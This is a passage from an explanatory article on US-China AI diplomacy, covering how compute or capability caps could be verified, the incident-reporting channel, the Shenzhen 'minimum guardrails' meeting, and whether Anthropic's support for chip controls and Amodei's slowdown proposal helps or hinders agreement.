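- **A limit on abilities** requires access to unreleased models, which companies and governments guard closely.
- **A limit on computing power** requires a count of chips and a record of what they are doing. Epoch AI's satellite study of the Horinger data centre left a wide margin of error, and pictures of cooling equipment cannot show whether chips are training a model or answering customers.
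- **Embedded evaluators** could see both, but China would have to admit them to its laboratories, and the United States would have to accept equivalent inspectors in its own.

China's rented and smuggled chips make the count even harder. Lifland favours caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research, and thinks Amodei puts too much weight on blocking models that cross a threshold of ability without enough safety work.

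### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed on new channels in September 2026. Before Xi's state visit to Washington, economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both sides to use the September talks to discuss loss of control and how to moderate the speed of development.

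The US and Chinese governments announced more modest steps. They will hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round due by November, and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their statements, both printed in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

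Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which gives no details of them. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for cooperation on security risks and for keeping AI under human control.

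Treasury Secretary Bessent said more specifically in a television interview the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would restrict how armies use AI, but not how fast companies develop it.

### Whether Anthropic's posture helps

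The case that it helps starts with the Shenzhen meeting, where the presidents discussed guardrails even though Washington's new rule on data centres serving Chinese companies took effect that day. The chip controls that Anthropic supports have not stopped Beijing from talking about safety. They may also give Washington something to bargain with, since a threat to throttle China would mean little if China didn't need American chips. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are a small trial of the kind of inspection a treaty would require.

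Beijing initially rejected Amodei's proposal. The commerce ministry called the essay proof that Washington was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Singer thinks the rejection reflects the present rivalry more than a permanent position, and that Beijing may change its mind as Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

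The proposal's terms may do more lasting damage than its tone. Amodei wants to widen America's lead over the next three to five years, which to Beijing looks much like the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib say it will refuse. He has also said little about what the two countries could agree on. In a CBS interview that Shultz describes, the one treaty Amodei thought they could probably sign was a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

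The talks so far have avoided this conflict because an incident channel does not weaken either country's position. A slowdown would affect their positions directly, and Anthropic's posture probably makes a slowdown agreement harder unless Washington is prepared to relax some controls in return. But Anthropic does not negotiate for the United States, and Trump's opposition to global rules is a bigger obstacle than Amodei's writing.
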